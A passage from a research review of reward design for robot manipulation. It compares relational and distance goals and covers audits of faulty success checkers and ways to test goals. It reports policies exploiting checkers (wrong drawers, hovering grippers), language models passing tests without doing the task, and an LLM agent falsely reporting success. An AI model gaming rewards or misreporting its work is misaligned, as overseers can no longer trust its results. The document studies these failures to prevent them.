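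The relational agents failed on tall stacks because they built them from the top. To make a stack of three, an agent would put the top block on the middle one and then lift both onto the base. This doesn't work for a stack of four, because the gripper can't lift three blocks at once. Akakzia and Sigaud explain that the reward for each correct block led the agents to favor quick gains.

The reward seems to have given the agents no reason to prefer the right order. If only neighbouring blocks in a stack count as close, putting the top block on the one below completes the top block's relations, and putting a block on the base completes the base's relations. Either first move makes one more block correct, but only starting from the base leads to a finished stack. Target positions enforce this order because the top block's target is in mid-air until the blocks below are in place, so the arm can't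 leave the block there and move on. A relational goal could have the same effect if it included a condition on order, for example that no block may go onto another until the lower one is in its final place.

Akakzia and Sigaud also tested agents on relational goals left out of training. The agents still built 89–93% of combinations such as a pyramid beside a stack, if they had practised the parts separately. After training only on stacks of two, they built stacks of three 28% to 64% of the time, depending on the network. The position agents weren't tested this way, so these results don't show that relations have an advantage over distances.

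Neither study measured exploitation. The same predicates determined the reward and the success rate, so any unwanted arrangement that satisfied them would have counted as a success.

### Rewards without distance terms

Agents like DECSTR had to discover how to pick up a block. Researchers can now start from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which trains such a model further with the simulator's success checker as the only reward. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration of each task, it reached near-perfect performance. RIPT-VLA, which was deliberately designed without reward shaping, achieved a similar result.

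The starting policy matters because SimpleVLA-RL learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same task and making the actions in the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, it has no better attempts to learn from. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, but a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance. The usual argument for distance terms is that an agent may never reach the goal without them. This argument is therefore weaker for a robot that already succeeds occasionally. For real robots, ConRFT replaces the checker with a classifier trained on demonstrations labelled by people.

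A recent change to hindsight replay also suits relational goals. Many systems that learn from recorded data treat a state the robot reached as a goal to match in every detail, including the gripper's pose and speed. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, observe that reaching a state also shows how to reach every goal set that contains it. Their method randomly selects coordinates for each replayed state and requires only those to match, within a tolerance. A user can later choose which coordinates matter, such as a cube's position, without retraining the robot.

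Across five manipulation tasks and five learning methods, the approach raised average success from 24.5% to 55.0%. Agents trained only on the coordinates the task required reached 60.6%, but someone had to specify those coordinates in advance. The approach lowered success when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, from 82% to 54% with one learning method and from 61% to 30% with another.

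These goal sets are still target positions with some coordinates left out. Omitting coordinates can leave the cup's height or the gripper's pose unconstrained, but it can't express DC(cup, jug), which depends on where the two objects are relative to each other. The underlying idea still extends easily to such relations. A recorded state in which the cup is apart from the jug is an example of all 128 RCC-8 goals, out of 256, whose permitted set for that pair includes DC. Vélez García and colleagues did not test relations of this kind.

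### Learning from margin scores

A margin score provides a graded reward for a goal written in relations. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, set out the scores for SpaTiaL, the logic into which NL2SpaTiaL translates instructions. Each predicate compares a measurement with a constant:

- far from: the distance between the objects, minus the required distance.
- left of: the gap between the first object's right side and the second's left side, minus the required gap.
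- touching: the tolerance, minus the size of the gap or overlap.

Negation reverses the sign of a score. The score of an "and" is the smallest of its parts' scores. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Using the smallest score instead of the sum prevents a high score from making up for a low one. In the earlier tray example, two arrangements had the same total margin in centimetres, but the jug overhung the edge in only one of them.

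| Arrangement | NTPP(cup, tray) | NTPP(jug, tray) | DC(cup, jug) | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both objects 3 cm right of their targets | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| cup on target, jug 5 cm right of its target | 4 | −1 | 9 | 12 | −1 |

But the minimum also ranks arrangements that all satisfy the goal. Its highest value on the tray is about 5.4, when the cup is at (9.4, 9.4) and the jug at (19.6, 19.6), or in one of the three mirror images of that layout. Maximizing the minimum therefore turns the relational goal into a distance goal with targets that nobody chose, and the robot will move the objects towards one of these four layouts even if they already satisfied the relational goal.

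Luo and colleagues' way of planning a path avoids this by penalizing only the shortfall from a chosen margin η:

penalty = max(0, η − margin)

With η = 1 cm, the penalty guides the robot while the jug overhangs, and is zero once every relation holds by at least 1 cm. All arrangements that meet this margin are equally good, as they would be under a true-or-false goal with the same margin.

Scores combined by taking their minimum need comparable units. For "facing the same way", the SpaTiaL score is a tolerance minus a measure of misalignment, so it can never exceed the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the other scores are in centimetres, the whole goal can't score above 0.1. Once the cup and jug satisfy the other relations by a few millimetres, a robot that maximizes the score can raise it only by improving the alignment. Rescaling the scores changes this, but whoever writes the goal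 then has to choose weights, as with a sum of distances.

Rewarding the robot at every step can also let good moments compensate for bad ones. If the reward is the margin, ten steps at +1 outweigh one at −5, when the jug's centre is right over the tray's edge. To enforce "always", the score has to be the minimum margin over the whole attempt, which the robot learns only at the end. According to Wan and colleagues, a system called TGPO handles this delay by dividing a temporal formula into subgoals and lasting constraints and rewarding progress in stages.

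Another difficulty is that the minimum responds only to the worst relation, so improving any other goes unrewarded. It also changes abruptly when a different relation becomes the worst, which hinders methods that improve a plan by following the slope of its score. Luo and colleagues therefore use a smooth version:

smooth minimum = −τ log( e^(−x₁/τ) + e^(−x₂/τ) + … )

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the margins, and τ controls the smoothing. With τ = 1 cm, the two arrangements in the table score 0.95 and −1.01, close to their exact minimums. A larger τ makes the formula behave like an average. With τ = 10, three margins of 9, 9 and −1 score −6.5, while three margins of 1 score −10, so an arrangement that fails the goal ranks above one that meets it.

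The smooth minimum is never larger than the exact one, so a directional relation holds whenever its smoothed score is positive. For containment, touching, overlap and distance between shapes, other approximations can make the score slightly too high. Luo and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error, which shrinks with less smoothing and more sample points along the objects' outlines. A designer can prevent this error from causing false acceptances by subtracting the bound from the score.

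Luo and colleagues used these scores to plan paths that always stay clear of obstacles and eventually enter a goal region. The method started with paths that broke these rules and gradually repaired them. They note that a path that satisfies the formula is not always the most desirable one, and suggest adding rewards for smooth movement or finishing early.

The program also inferred rules from 30 demonstrations of an arm carrying an object past three obstacles. For each obstacle and each phase of the task, it kept the two candidate rules with the largest margins. Eleven of these twelve rules begin with "eventually". One, for example, requires the arm to be above the second obstacle at some point, which still allows it to hit the obstacle at another time. Selecting by margin favours such weak rules. The margin of an "eventually" rule is the relation's largest score over time, while the margin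 of an "always" rule is the smallest, so "eventually" always has at least as large a margin for the same relation. A large margin in the demonstrations is therefore a poor indicator of how much behaviour a rule excludes.

### Counting steps between relations

Relations without a margin can also guide a robot. The number of steps to the desired relation in the neighbourhood graph roughly measures progress, and designers could use it as a shaping potential.

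Camacho, Varley and colleagues, in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, tested a similar scheme. Their simulated robot had to put three coloured blocks into their designated bins. Programs detected whether each block was on the table, in the gripper or in its bin, and demonstrations showed which combinations could follow one another. This produced a graph, and the potential of a combination u was

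Φ(u) = γ^dist(u)

where dist(u) is the smallest number of steps from u to the goal and γ is the discount factor. The reward for moving from u to u′ was γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). It is 0 if the robot moves one step closer, and negative if it stays where it is or moves away.

The robot received no separate reward for finishing. If it starts D steps from the goal and gets there in T moves, the intermediate terms cancel and leave a total of γᵀ − γᴰ. This total is highest, at 0, when T = D, so the γᵀ term rewards the robot for finishing quickly.

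The robot learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps when it received this reward and had its current place in the graph as an input. With the reward alone, it needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate. When it had its place in the graph as an input but received a reward only at the end, it never learned a good policy. Camacho and colleagues did not compare the potential with one based on distance.

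The graph for RCC-8 is known in advance, so building it requires no demonstrations. Suppose the cup slides onto the tray from the left, at y = 15, and γ is 0.9.

| Cup's relation to the tray | x coordinate of the cup's centre | Steps to NTPP | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | less than −4 | 4 | 0.66 |
| EC | −4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| PO | between −4 and 4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| TPP | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| NTPP | between 4 and 26 | 0 | 1 |

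A cup that starts at x = −50 has to travel 46 cm before its potential changes, whereas a potential based on distance would rise with every centimetre. Dividing DC into bands such as near and far would add steps, and bands 1 cm wide would amount to measuring the distance. A sparse graph is probably enough for a pretrained robot that sometimes succeeds, but not for one that starts by moving at random.

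With several objects, the designer could add up the steps for each pair. This count may be misleading, for instance when the robot has to take the jug off the tray before the teapot will fit. Under the conditions of the shaping theorem, a misleading count or distance can slow learning but can't change which policies are best, so the designer can use whichever helps the robot learn faster.

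## How relational goals are exploited, and how to test one

Suppose a robot earns 1 if a relational goal holds at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. A well-placed cup then can't make up for an overhanging jug, as it could if the reward were based on a sum of distances. The designer loses this protection by rewarding parts of the goal separately, as happened with the agents that built stacks from the top down.

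But the robot can still exploit any difference between what the checker tests and what the author wants. Its expected reward is the probability that the checker passes the attempt, which has two parts:

expected reward = P(passes, and the author would accept) + P(passes, and the author would reject)

Suppose the robot can either lower the cup onto the tray, which works 80% of the time because the cup sometimes tips, or hold the cup in the air above the tray, which works 95% of the time. The three tray relations ignore height, so success earns the same reward either way. Holding the cup earns 0.95 on average and putting it down earns 0.80, so training will favour holding it.

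### Why relations alone give no guarantee

Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if some change of policy raises its expected return but lowers the expected return under the true reward. A relational goal may look safe by this definition because it seems only to ignore distinctions between outcomes, not to reverse them. Suppose the goal's author values three outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to the author | Relational reward |
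|---|---|---|
| cup on its target | 1 | 1 |
| cup barely inside the tray | 0.2 | 1 |
| cup on the table beside the tray | 0 | 0 |

The relational reward never scores one outcome above another that the goal's author prefers, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that always leaves the cup barely inside the tray earns 1 but is worth only 0.2 to the author. A policy that puts the cup on its target 80% of the time and leaves it beside the tray otherwise earns only 0.8 but is worth 0.8. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a bell curve as the true reward and a step function as the proxy.

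They also prove that if the agent can use any randomized policy, two rewards that never rank policies in opposite orders must rank them all identically, unless one gives every policy the same score. The three outcomes in the table show why. A policy amounts to three probabilities that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Policies with equal expected reward lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different levels of reward are parallel. The author's values produce another set of parallel lines. If the two sets run in different directions, some change of policy will raise the reward and lower the value.

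The proof does not depend on how the designer computes the reward. A distance goal rewritten in RCC-8 or OPRA is still a reward function, and it is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. The result still holds when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some different reward is always safe to optimize, but it may not be the one the designer wrote.

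As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it is safe to leave details out if all of them together matter less than any one detail that remains. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only the attic, the robot earns nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, although together they matter twice as much. By this standard, almost all the PARCC rules that people wrote for packing a box were unsafe for anyone who cared about the box as much as about the order of the colours, because they left the box out.

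A hackable reward does not always lead to exploitation, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example, always leaving the cup barely inside the tray has a true reward of 0.2. That is a hack if the robot's original policy had a true reward of 0.5, but an improvement if the robot used to leave the cup on the table. Whether relational goals are exploitable in this sense depends on the robot and on which unwanted states its checker accepts.

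### Sixty-one faults in success checkers

In November 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit of the success checkers in three simulated robot benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. In their method, SimAudit, a language model reads a task's instruction and lists what must be true for the task to be done. The model separately reads the checker's code and lists what the code accepts. It then proposes up to four states that satisfy one list but not the other, and writes programs to produce those states in the simulator. Another model, which sees pictures of the scene but not the code, judges whether the task is done.

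SimAudit proposed 568 states for 142 tasks, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases. The visual review rejected about two thirds of these, often because the state could arise only if the simulator teleported an object into place. This left 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks, 40 of them false acceptances and 21 false rejections. Two people checked and confirmed all 61. More than a third of the tasks had a faulty checker, and SimAudit probably missed some faults because it was limited to four proposals per task.

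| Cause | False acceptances | False rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | 0 | "Shake bottle" passes when the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm without shaking it |
| Indirect signal | 10 | 6 | A cup stands on its coaster, but the task fails because the last command to the gripper was 0.7 and the checker requires more than 0.8 |
| Unstated requirement | 0 | 15 | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same |
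| Loose geometry | 10 | 0 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Momentary success | 3 | 0 | A stack of three blocks passes and is falling 60 milliseconds later |

The most common type of defect varied by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were false acceptances, whereas in RoboDojo 9 of the 12 were false rejections. RoboTwin had 20 false acceptances and 11 false rejections.

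Some of the false acceptances may be fairly harmless. In ten RoboTwin defects, the checker passed an attempt while the object was still in the gripper. When Song and colleagues continued these simulations and opened the gripper, the object ended up in the right place every time, but the checker also passes a robot that stops before letting go.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and used both versions to score the same attempts by publicly released policies. On RoboTwin, where they ran five policies on all 50 tasks, the repairs changed between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts. The largest change on any benchmark was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where the repairs changed 9.1% of verdicts (ten attempts) and raised its success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. That evaluation used only the 11 tasks with known defects, with ten layouts of each. The repairs did not change the ranking of policies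 on any benchmark.

Errors on single tasks can be much larger than these averages. In "click bell", the original checker relied on a contact point, which the simulator can report even when two objects are up to 2 cm apart. With the repaired checker, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%. Another policy, π0.5, lost all its successes because its gripper always stopped above the bell, while a third, LingBot-VA, kept all of its successes. Weaker policies also tended to have a larger share of undeserved successes. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA originally succeeded in 93.1% of its attempts, and the repairs reversed 3.3% of those successes. π0.5 originally succeeded in 46.2%, and the repairs reversed 10.2% of those successes.

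### Which faults would a relation calculus prevent?

Song and colleagues did not examine this, but their five causes allow a rough answer. A relation calculus would prevent many of the unstated requirements, which often concern an exact position or angle. One checker rejected a stapler on its mat because it was turned by 5°, and another required two bottles at the centre of the table. Someone who writes a goal using only the relations in the instruction, such as "the stapler is on the mat", has no reason to include an angle. This reduces false rejections but does not stop an agent from exploiting the goal.

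A calculus such as RCC-8 would also prevent some of the errors caused by loose geometric checks. A straw that lies across a cup's rim touches the cup's convex hull from outside (EC), while a straw that stands in the cup partly overlaps the hull (PO). A goal that requires PO, TPP or NTPP therefore accepts only the standing straw. But RCC-8 has no relation for orientation, so it would not fix another RoboCasa365 defect, in which an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee.

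The other causes would mostly remain. A predicate Released(mouse) that reads the command sent to the gripper has the same fault in any notation. RCC-8 cannot express shaking, and a momentary success still passes unless the author adds a hold time. A program could list pairs of objects with no specified relation, which might expose some missing conditions. For example, one instruction is to place a stack of blocks at the centre, but the checker accepts the stack elsewhere.

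Even if a calculus removed every unstated requirement and every case of loose geometry, 36 of the 61 defects would remain. These include 30 of the 40 false acceptances, which are the defects an agent can exploit.

The calculus itself can also introduce faults. For example, a cup about to fall off the table can still satisfy a partial overlap (PO) goal, and a goal that requires the west (W) tile can exclude good positions. "Left" is ambiguous without a stated viewpoint, and sensor noise can change whether a relation of exact contact holds.

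The audit's checkers mix relations with distances, so it does not compare the two. For example, many RoboCasa365 tasks share helper functions that test for contact and measure horizontal distance. Song and colleagues also did not train a policy against any of the checkers, so the audit shows where exploits are possible but not how often they arise in training.

This difference matters because researchers also use such checkers as rewards. Wan and colleagues write that when a checker only ranks policies, its errors tend to average out. When it provides the reward, training pushes the policy toward states where the checker is wrong, and a single region of such states can be enough to make the checker unusable. According to their survey, researchers have shown models learning to pass a final-state test without doing the task, but only with language models on reasoning problems, not with robot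 policies.

One reason may be that the same test often provides both the reward and the final score. For example, *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses a cup height of at least 20 cm as both the reward condition for grasping the cup and the criterion for success. If a policy found a way to raise the cup without grasping it, the exploit would count as a success.

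### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) did train robot policies on a faulty reward, although this reward came from a learned model. The policies controlled a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some training runs used rewards from Robometer, a model that evaluates camera images against the instruction, and others used the simulator's own completion signal. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer was open by at least 54 mm.

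| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The 1.6-point increase could be chance, since its margin of error is 3.6 points. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer had worked.

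Robometer also distinguishes successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieve very little and score low. But it gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, almost as high as for successes (0.64) and far above the average for all attempts (0.32).

Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximizes reward but penalizes changes to the original policy. For the best possible policy,

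new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Wrong-drawer attempts meet this condition, as 0.61 is more than 0.32.

A rough calculation comes close to the measured result. If β = 0.5 and every attempt gets the average reward for its type, the formula predicts that wrong-drawer failures will rise from 14% to 23% and successes from 17% to 30%. The measured rates after training were 25% and 27%.

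The researchers also used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In another task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the correct cube. In one of three arrangements, Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than correct ones (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, as predicted.

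The drawer result also held on a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials with policies trained on Robometer and in 10.0% with policies trained on the completion signal.

These results do not favour relations over distances. The success condition is itself a measured distance with a threshold. Starting from a different policy, the researchers also tested a graded reward for each step's progress towards completing the task. Success rose by 13.3 points. Wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.6 points, which could be chance. So a graded reward can be safe here too, provided it measures the right drawer.

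Robometer correctly identified the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer. A relational goal would have the same problem if a vision model identified the wrong object as the "middle drawer". The experiment supports stating conditions explicitly for particular objects, whether those conditions are relations or distances.

The corrected images in the table reflect the same idea. After each attempt, the program returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, made new images of the scene, and had Robometer score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward. The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. A relational rule that forbids all changes to unnamed objects is too strict for the same reason.

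### An argument for pass-or-fail rewards

The same formula suggests that true-or-false goals have an advantage. If r can only be 0 or 1, training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so the ratio of unwanted to wanted passes stays the same. Suppose a policy starts with 18% wanted passes, 2% unwanted passes and 80% failures. If training eliminates the failures, the policy ends with 90% wanted passes and 10% unwanted ones.

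A graded reward can make the ratio worse. In the tray example, the distance sum gives −5 to a cup that overhangs the edge and −9 to one that stands safely further away. With β = 2, the formula multiplies the ratio of overhanging to safe cups by e², or about 7.4. This is an argument for any pass-or-fail reward, including one based on a distance with a tolerance.

The argument has limits. The formula only reweights the policy's existing behaviour, and Luo, Xu and colleagues note that full training also creates new behaviour. If later rewards count for less, or movement is penalised, a quick unwanted pass gets more reward than a slow wanted one. Keeping the ratio unchanged also doesn't help if it was already bad. None of π0.5's passes on "click bell" were deserved, so reweighting them would only make the gripper hover above the bell more often.

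### The wrong moka pot

Naming an object in a goal helps only if the name refers to the right object. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that wrote their own programs to control a simulated robot and could not see the checkers. An agent told to put the left moka pot on the stove used all seven cameras to work out which pot was on the left, then placed it 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner, but the checker rejected it.

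The task comes from a variant of the LIBERO benchmark. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes LIBERO's success conditions as combinations of predicates such as On and In. The instruction named the left pot, but the condition was On(moka_pot_1, burner), and moka_pot_1 was the pot on the right. Nine of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. An agent trained on this checker would learn to move the pot on the right when told to move the one on the left.

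The goal used the correct relation, "on", but applied it to the wrong pot. A program could catch this error by testing whether Left(moka_pot_1, moka_pot_2) holds in the starting scene, from the viewpoint the instruction assumes. It could run the same kind of test for any object that an instruction identifies by a relation.

Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed attempts by an agent running Claude Opus 5. In 79, the checker used a criterion that the instruction didn't state, and in another 19 it contradicted the instruction. Together these causes account for 59 of the 104 failures on the LIBERO tasks. In 14 attempts, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm, but the checker required more than 140 mm to count it as open. In eight others, the goal required a 100 mm wide mug to fit into a 55 mm slot. A relation calculus ignores size, so it would accept that goal as consistent.

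In another attempt, naming the right object in the goal exposed the agent's mistake. Asked to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket, the agent took a can of tomatoes and left the soup on the table. It reported success after checking that the can and the cream cheese were in the basket, without checking that it had the right can.

### How to test a relational goal

Testing can begin before any training, using states where the goal's author knows whether the goal should count as met. For the tray goal, these states might include the following.

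| Type of state | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial completion | the cup is on the tray, and the jug is still on the table | reject |
| Partial completion | the gripper holds the cup above the tray | reject |
| Wrong object | a sugar bowl stands where the cup should be | reject |
| Valid alternative | the cup and jug stand apart at the far end of the tray | accept |
| Boundary | the cup overhangs the tray's edge by 1 mm | reject |
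| Boundary | the cup is 1 mm inside the tray's edge | the author decides |
| Momentary success | the cup slides across the tray and off the far side | reject |

To test for partial completions, the tester builds a state for each condition in the instruction that meets every condition except that one. The conditions should come from the instruction, because a list taken from the formula would repeat its omissions. SimAudit separates the two descriptions for a similar reason. In the table, only the cup held above the tray exposes a fault in the three tray relations.

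Benchmark designers often check that a goal accepts their own demonstration, but this tests only one way of completing the task. Testing other valid solutions, such as those that place objects in different positions, rotate an object or change the order of steps, can reveal correct results that the goal wrongly rejects. These false rejections matter because a goal that rejects everything is useless, even though it can't be exploited.

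For every threshold, the tester builds two boundary states, one just inside it and one just outside. On a real robot, each state needs repeated readings because noise can change the verdict.

The repaired checkers of Song and colleagues use a **hold time**, accepting a success only after the conditions have held for one second. They still passed all 1,233 expert demonstrations that the researchers used to check them. Many evaluations don't require a hold time. Vélez García and colleagues, for example, count an attempt as successful if any intermediate state meets the goal. The tasks in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) can include "hold-for" conditions. After the policy finishes, the simulator usually lets the scene settle for 60 control steps before checking the goal.

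An audit of this kind is cheap. SimAudit cost an average of $0.78 and 18 minutes per task.

The next test uses the policy the designer plans to train. Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend running it once before training, labelling each attempt by type, and scoring the attempts with the proposed reward. If an unwanted type scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with, training will probably make it more common. The predictions from this check were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them after training. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

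With a pass-or-fail goal, an attempt's average reward is its chance of passing. Suppose the checker passes 30% of the attempts in which the gripper hovers above the bell. Hovering will become more common at first if the checker passes 20% of all the policy's attempts, but less common if it passes 60%. A fault in the checker that does little harm with a strong policy can therefore be dangerous with a weak one.

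The last test is to train a policy against the goal and judge the results with separate checkers. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with both the training checker and a panel of checkers that played no part in training, then dividing the panel's gain by the training checker's gain. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% on the training checker and from 18% to 48% on the panel, the ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, meaning the panel measures only half as much improvement. The panel could consist of people, who are more expensive but less likely to share the checker's omissions. Repeating the test with longer training would show whether a stronger search finds more exploits.

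Selecting among a policy's proposed actions can also exploit a goal, and it takes less computation than training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy proposes up to 75 short action sequences at a time, a simulator predicts their results, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. In one condition, each predicted coordinate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If all 75 sequences were equally good and the score depended on one coordinate, the highest-scoring one would appear about 24 cm better than it was. Selection therefore favours errors that raise the score, even though the policy was not trained against the checker.

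### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent on relational and distance versions of a goal and counted how often it exploits each. Akakzia and Sigaud trained block-stacking agents on both kinds of goal but did not look for unwanted successes. Wan and colleagues report that robotics still has no shared benchmark for measuring how exploitable checkers are.

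The closest comparison concerns language models that write code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares a reward for passing every test with one proportional to the number of tests passed. Exploitation began slightly later with the proportional reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both rewards led to about the same amount of exploitation in the end. This is some evidence that giving partial credit matters less than one might expect. It is only weak evidence about distances, since both rewards used the same pass-or-fail tests.

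A direct experiment would need at least four versions of each goal, to separate the effect of relations from the effect of grading.

| | Graded | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | smallest margin score | all relations hold |
| Distances | negative sum of distances | every object is within a tolerance |

Goal set size is another difference to control. If the relational goal has more unwanted successes, this may be only because the tray relations leave the cup far more room than a 2 cm tolerance does. One remedy is to add a tight relational version, such as one that requires the whole cup to be in the jug's W tile.

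The experiment would also need many people to write the goals, because most exploits depend on what a goal's writer forgot or misunderstood. Each person would write both relational and distance goals, in random order, from the same description of what a customer wants. The robot would train under the same conditions for every goal, and judges would watch the results without knowing which goal it had trained on.

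The researchers would need about 430 independent results for each version to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing an exploitation rate of 10% from one of 5%. Many attempts by one trained policy don't count as independent, because they are likely to share the same exploit. Most of the work would therefore be repeating the training with goals written by different people, which is practical in simulation but would be slow on real robots.
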